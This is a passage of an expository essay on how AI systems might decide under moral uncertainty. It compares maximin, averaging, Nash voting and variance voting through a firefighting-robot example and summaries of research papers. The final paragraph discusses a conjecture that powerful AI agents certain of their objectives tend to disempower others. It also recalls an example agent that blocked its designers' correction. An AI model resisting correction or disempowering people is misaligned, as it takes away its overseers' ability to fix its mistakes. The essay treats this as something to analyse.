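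In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) explores a form of bargaining in which each theory receives a share of the person's resources in proportion to its credence. If Heiyau had 1 percent credence in insect suffering, the theory that favours insects would start with 1 percent of her money instead of nearly all of it. This limits fanaticism well when the resource is money, but it is less helpful to the robot because a rescue can't be divided among theories.

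### Splitting a theory into variants

My Favourite Theory depends on what counts as one theory. Suppose we give deontology 40 percent credence and utilitarianism 60 percent, so utilitarianism is the favourite. If we split utilitarianism into two almost identical versions with 30 percent each, deontology becomes the favourite and the robot goes right. Splitting can also push a theory below a credence cut-off, as discussed earlier under how to choose the set.

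Adding exact copies of a theory doesn't change the result under maximin, as the office example showed, or under minimax regret. It also doesn't change the result under averaging, variance voting or Nash bargaining if the copies split the original's credence. In Nash bargaining, two copies with credence 0.3 each have the same effect as one theory with credence 0.6, because g^0.3 × g^0.3 = g^0.6, where g is the theory's gain.

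But variants are rarely exact copies, and one that is only slightly stricter can change the maximin choice. MacAskill and colleagues argue that for any theory and any positive number k, there is a distinct theory whose gaps between options are k times as large. If we add a version of utilitarianism with scores 10,000 times as large, it gives the left room −10,000, the compromise −12,000 and the right room −20,000, so maximin now sends the robot left. If the new version's credence were one in a billion, it would barely change the averages. If the set includes every amplified version, no option has a lowest score. A designer who uses maximin therefore has to decide which versions of each theory to include, and that decision can matter more than which theories she chooses.

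### When harm is grave and irreversible

The case for letting a strict theory decide is strongest when an act would do severe and permanent damage if the theory were true, because people who later came to accept the theory couldn't undo the act. The credences may also be little more than guesses. MacAskill and colleagues mention that one might defend maximin for uncertainty about facts when someone has no clue what probabilities to assign, and the same defence could apply to uncertainty about moral theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it may be appropriate for someone almost certain of consequentialism to refuse to kill one person for a somewhat greater good, because she still has some credence in a rule against killing.

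However, averaging can forbid that killing too if the rule's score is low enough. It can also account for irreversibility. Suppose a developer wants to drain the last wetland where a species lives. Draining it scores 10 under a theory with 90 percent credence and −50 under one with 10 percent, while leaving it alone scores 0 under both. Draining now therefore averages 4. Suppose also that a year's delay would lower the score for draining by 1 point under the first theory, and that people would settle the moral question in that time. The developer would then drain the wetland only if the first theory proved right, so waiting averages 0.9 × 9, or 8.1, and averaging recommends it.

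The rules disagree if nobody expects to learn anything more. Averaging then favours draining the wetland, while maximin protects it forever, however small the credence in the second theory becomes. According to Szabo and colleagues, the literature treats maximin as inferior to averaging because it disregards credence. In an emergency, refusing to act can also have irreversible effects. Whichever room the robot neglects will burn, so caution about permanent harm doesn't determine where it should go. Maximin is easier to defend when some option, such as a short delay, is not seriously wrong under any plausible theory.

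### Training agents on trolley problems

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained agents with two voting rules in small grid worlds. In each world, a runaway trolley is heading for X people, and the agent can turn it onto a track with one bystander. Turning the trolley scores −1 under both utilitarianism and deontology. Letting it run scores −X under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology, which counts only the harm the agent causes.

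Nash voting, which differs from Nash bargaining, gives each theory a separate learning agent with an equal budget of votes. The agents vote for or against each action, and the system weights their votes by the credence in each theory and takes the action with the highest total. Votes use up the budget, so an agent may save some for later. In a single trolley problem, each agent used all its votes on its favourite action, and the theory with the higher credence won however many people were on the track. When there were two trolley problems in a row and the agents didn't know the stakes of the second, they sometimes saved votes for it, and the first decision began to depend on the number of people on the track.

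Variance voting was sensitive to the stakes even with one decision. Ecoffet and Lehman average each theory's variance over all the situations the agent meets, so a theory has more influence when the stakes are unusually high by its own standard.

Another world added a compromise:

| | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push a man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| Turn it towards two people | −2 | −1 |
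| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Nash voting almost never led to the compromise, turning the trolley, because the theory with more credence could impose its favourite option, either pushing the man or doing nothing. When the theories trained against unpredictable opponents, they voted less tactically and sometimes reached the compromise. Variance voting led to the compromise whenever the theories' credences were fairly close.

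But variance voting was sensitive to adding an option that both theories rank last. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button to the original problem, scored −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The agent never pressed the button, but it now often let the trolley run where it would previously have turned the trolley. Suppose that five people are on the track and we equalize variance over this one decision. Without the button, the agent turns the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50 percent. With the button, that threshold rises to about 89 percent, because the −300 score greatly increases utilitarianism's variance, and equalizing variance then shrinks the difference between one death and five. Nash voting did not have this problem, but its training was often unstable.

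These experiments show how the rules behave when an agent has to learn them, but the designers supplied the theories' scores by hand. Ecoffet and Lehman leave open how to produce such scores in realistic settings. They show how to avoid retraining when credences change, by training the agent under many credences and giving it the current ones as an input.

### Credences that depend on the situation

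More recently, Szabo and Modgil (2026) questioned in *Accounting for Context* whether each theory should have one fixed weight. They move the firefighting robot to a hospital in a country under blockade, where the left room contains scarce insulin and the right room an unconscious patient. The utilitarian case for the left room depends on how long the blockade will last, which a small robot with little time can't predict well. They therefore reduce the credence in utilitarianism when the robot evaluates the left room, but not when it evaluates the right.

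Letting a theory's weight vary between acts can make the robot choose an act that every theory ranks below another. Suppose the left room scores 10 under utilitarianism and 2 under deontology, and the right room scores 9 and 1. With equal credences, the right room averages 5. If we cut utilitarianism's weight for the left room to a tenth and rescale the weights to add up to one, the left room averages only 2.7, so the robot chooses the right room. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of rules can produce such reversals. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and argue that such a reversal isn't necessarily a defect.

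Maximin would pick the left room here, because its choice doesn't depend on the weights. That avoids the reversal, but it also means that doubts about a theory's reliability can't affect the choice if they appear only in the theory's credence. One could instead correct the utilitarian score for the poor forecast, and any of the rules could then use the corrected score.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) instead lets designers rank the theories. In its running example, stealing insulin is best under utilitarianism and waiting is best under an absolutist theory. A higher-ranked theory takes priority over a lower-ranked one, however much value is at stake under the lower-ranked theory. Designers can therefore keep an unlikely strict theory from controlling the decision by ranking it low, but whichever theory they rank at the top gets that same absolute control. If two conflicting theories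 share a rank, the planner needs another way to choose between them.

### Can any single ranking be acceptable?

All these rules try to combine theories into a decision. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that high-stakes systems shouldn't use a function that ranks every possible outcome, because some widely held moral principles can't all be true of any such ranking. One of his examples is a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about populations of different sizes:

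1. Start with a very happy population, A, that is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living.
2. Make everyone in A slightly happier and add many people whose lives are barely worth living. This doesn't make things worse.
3. Replace this unequal population with an equal one of the same size, in which everyone is slightly better off than the people added in step 2. If the added group was large enough, this is at least as good.
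4. Make everyone slightly happier again, which is an improvement.

The final population is therefore better than A. But its members' lives are still barely worth living, so by step 1 it can't be better than A. Any complete ranking violates at least one of the four principles behind these steps. Eckersley notes that such theorems apply to moral parliaments and the soft-min. They apply to maximin too, since it also gives every outcome a single score.

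He proposes leaving some comparisons open. At least two of the comparisons in the cycle must be open, because if only one were, the others would settle it. Another possibility is to assign probabilities to complete rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of violating them must add up to at least 1, and at least one principle must have at least a 25 percent chance of being violated. For a cycle of m principles, that minimum is 1/m.

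The system still has to choose what to do. Eckersley suggests that it could take the action most likely to be best if that action is clearly more likely to be best than any other, and otherwise ask a person. It could also do nothing, choose at random or look for a clearly better option. He considers none of these ideal, and a person who supervises the system may violate the same principles over a series of decisions.

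He also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while agents that are uncertain of their objectives won't, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. The claim about uncertain agents looks doubtful for an agent that uses maximin. The earlier maximin agent with two candidate objectives blocked its designers' correction, even though the correction threatened only the mistaken objective.
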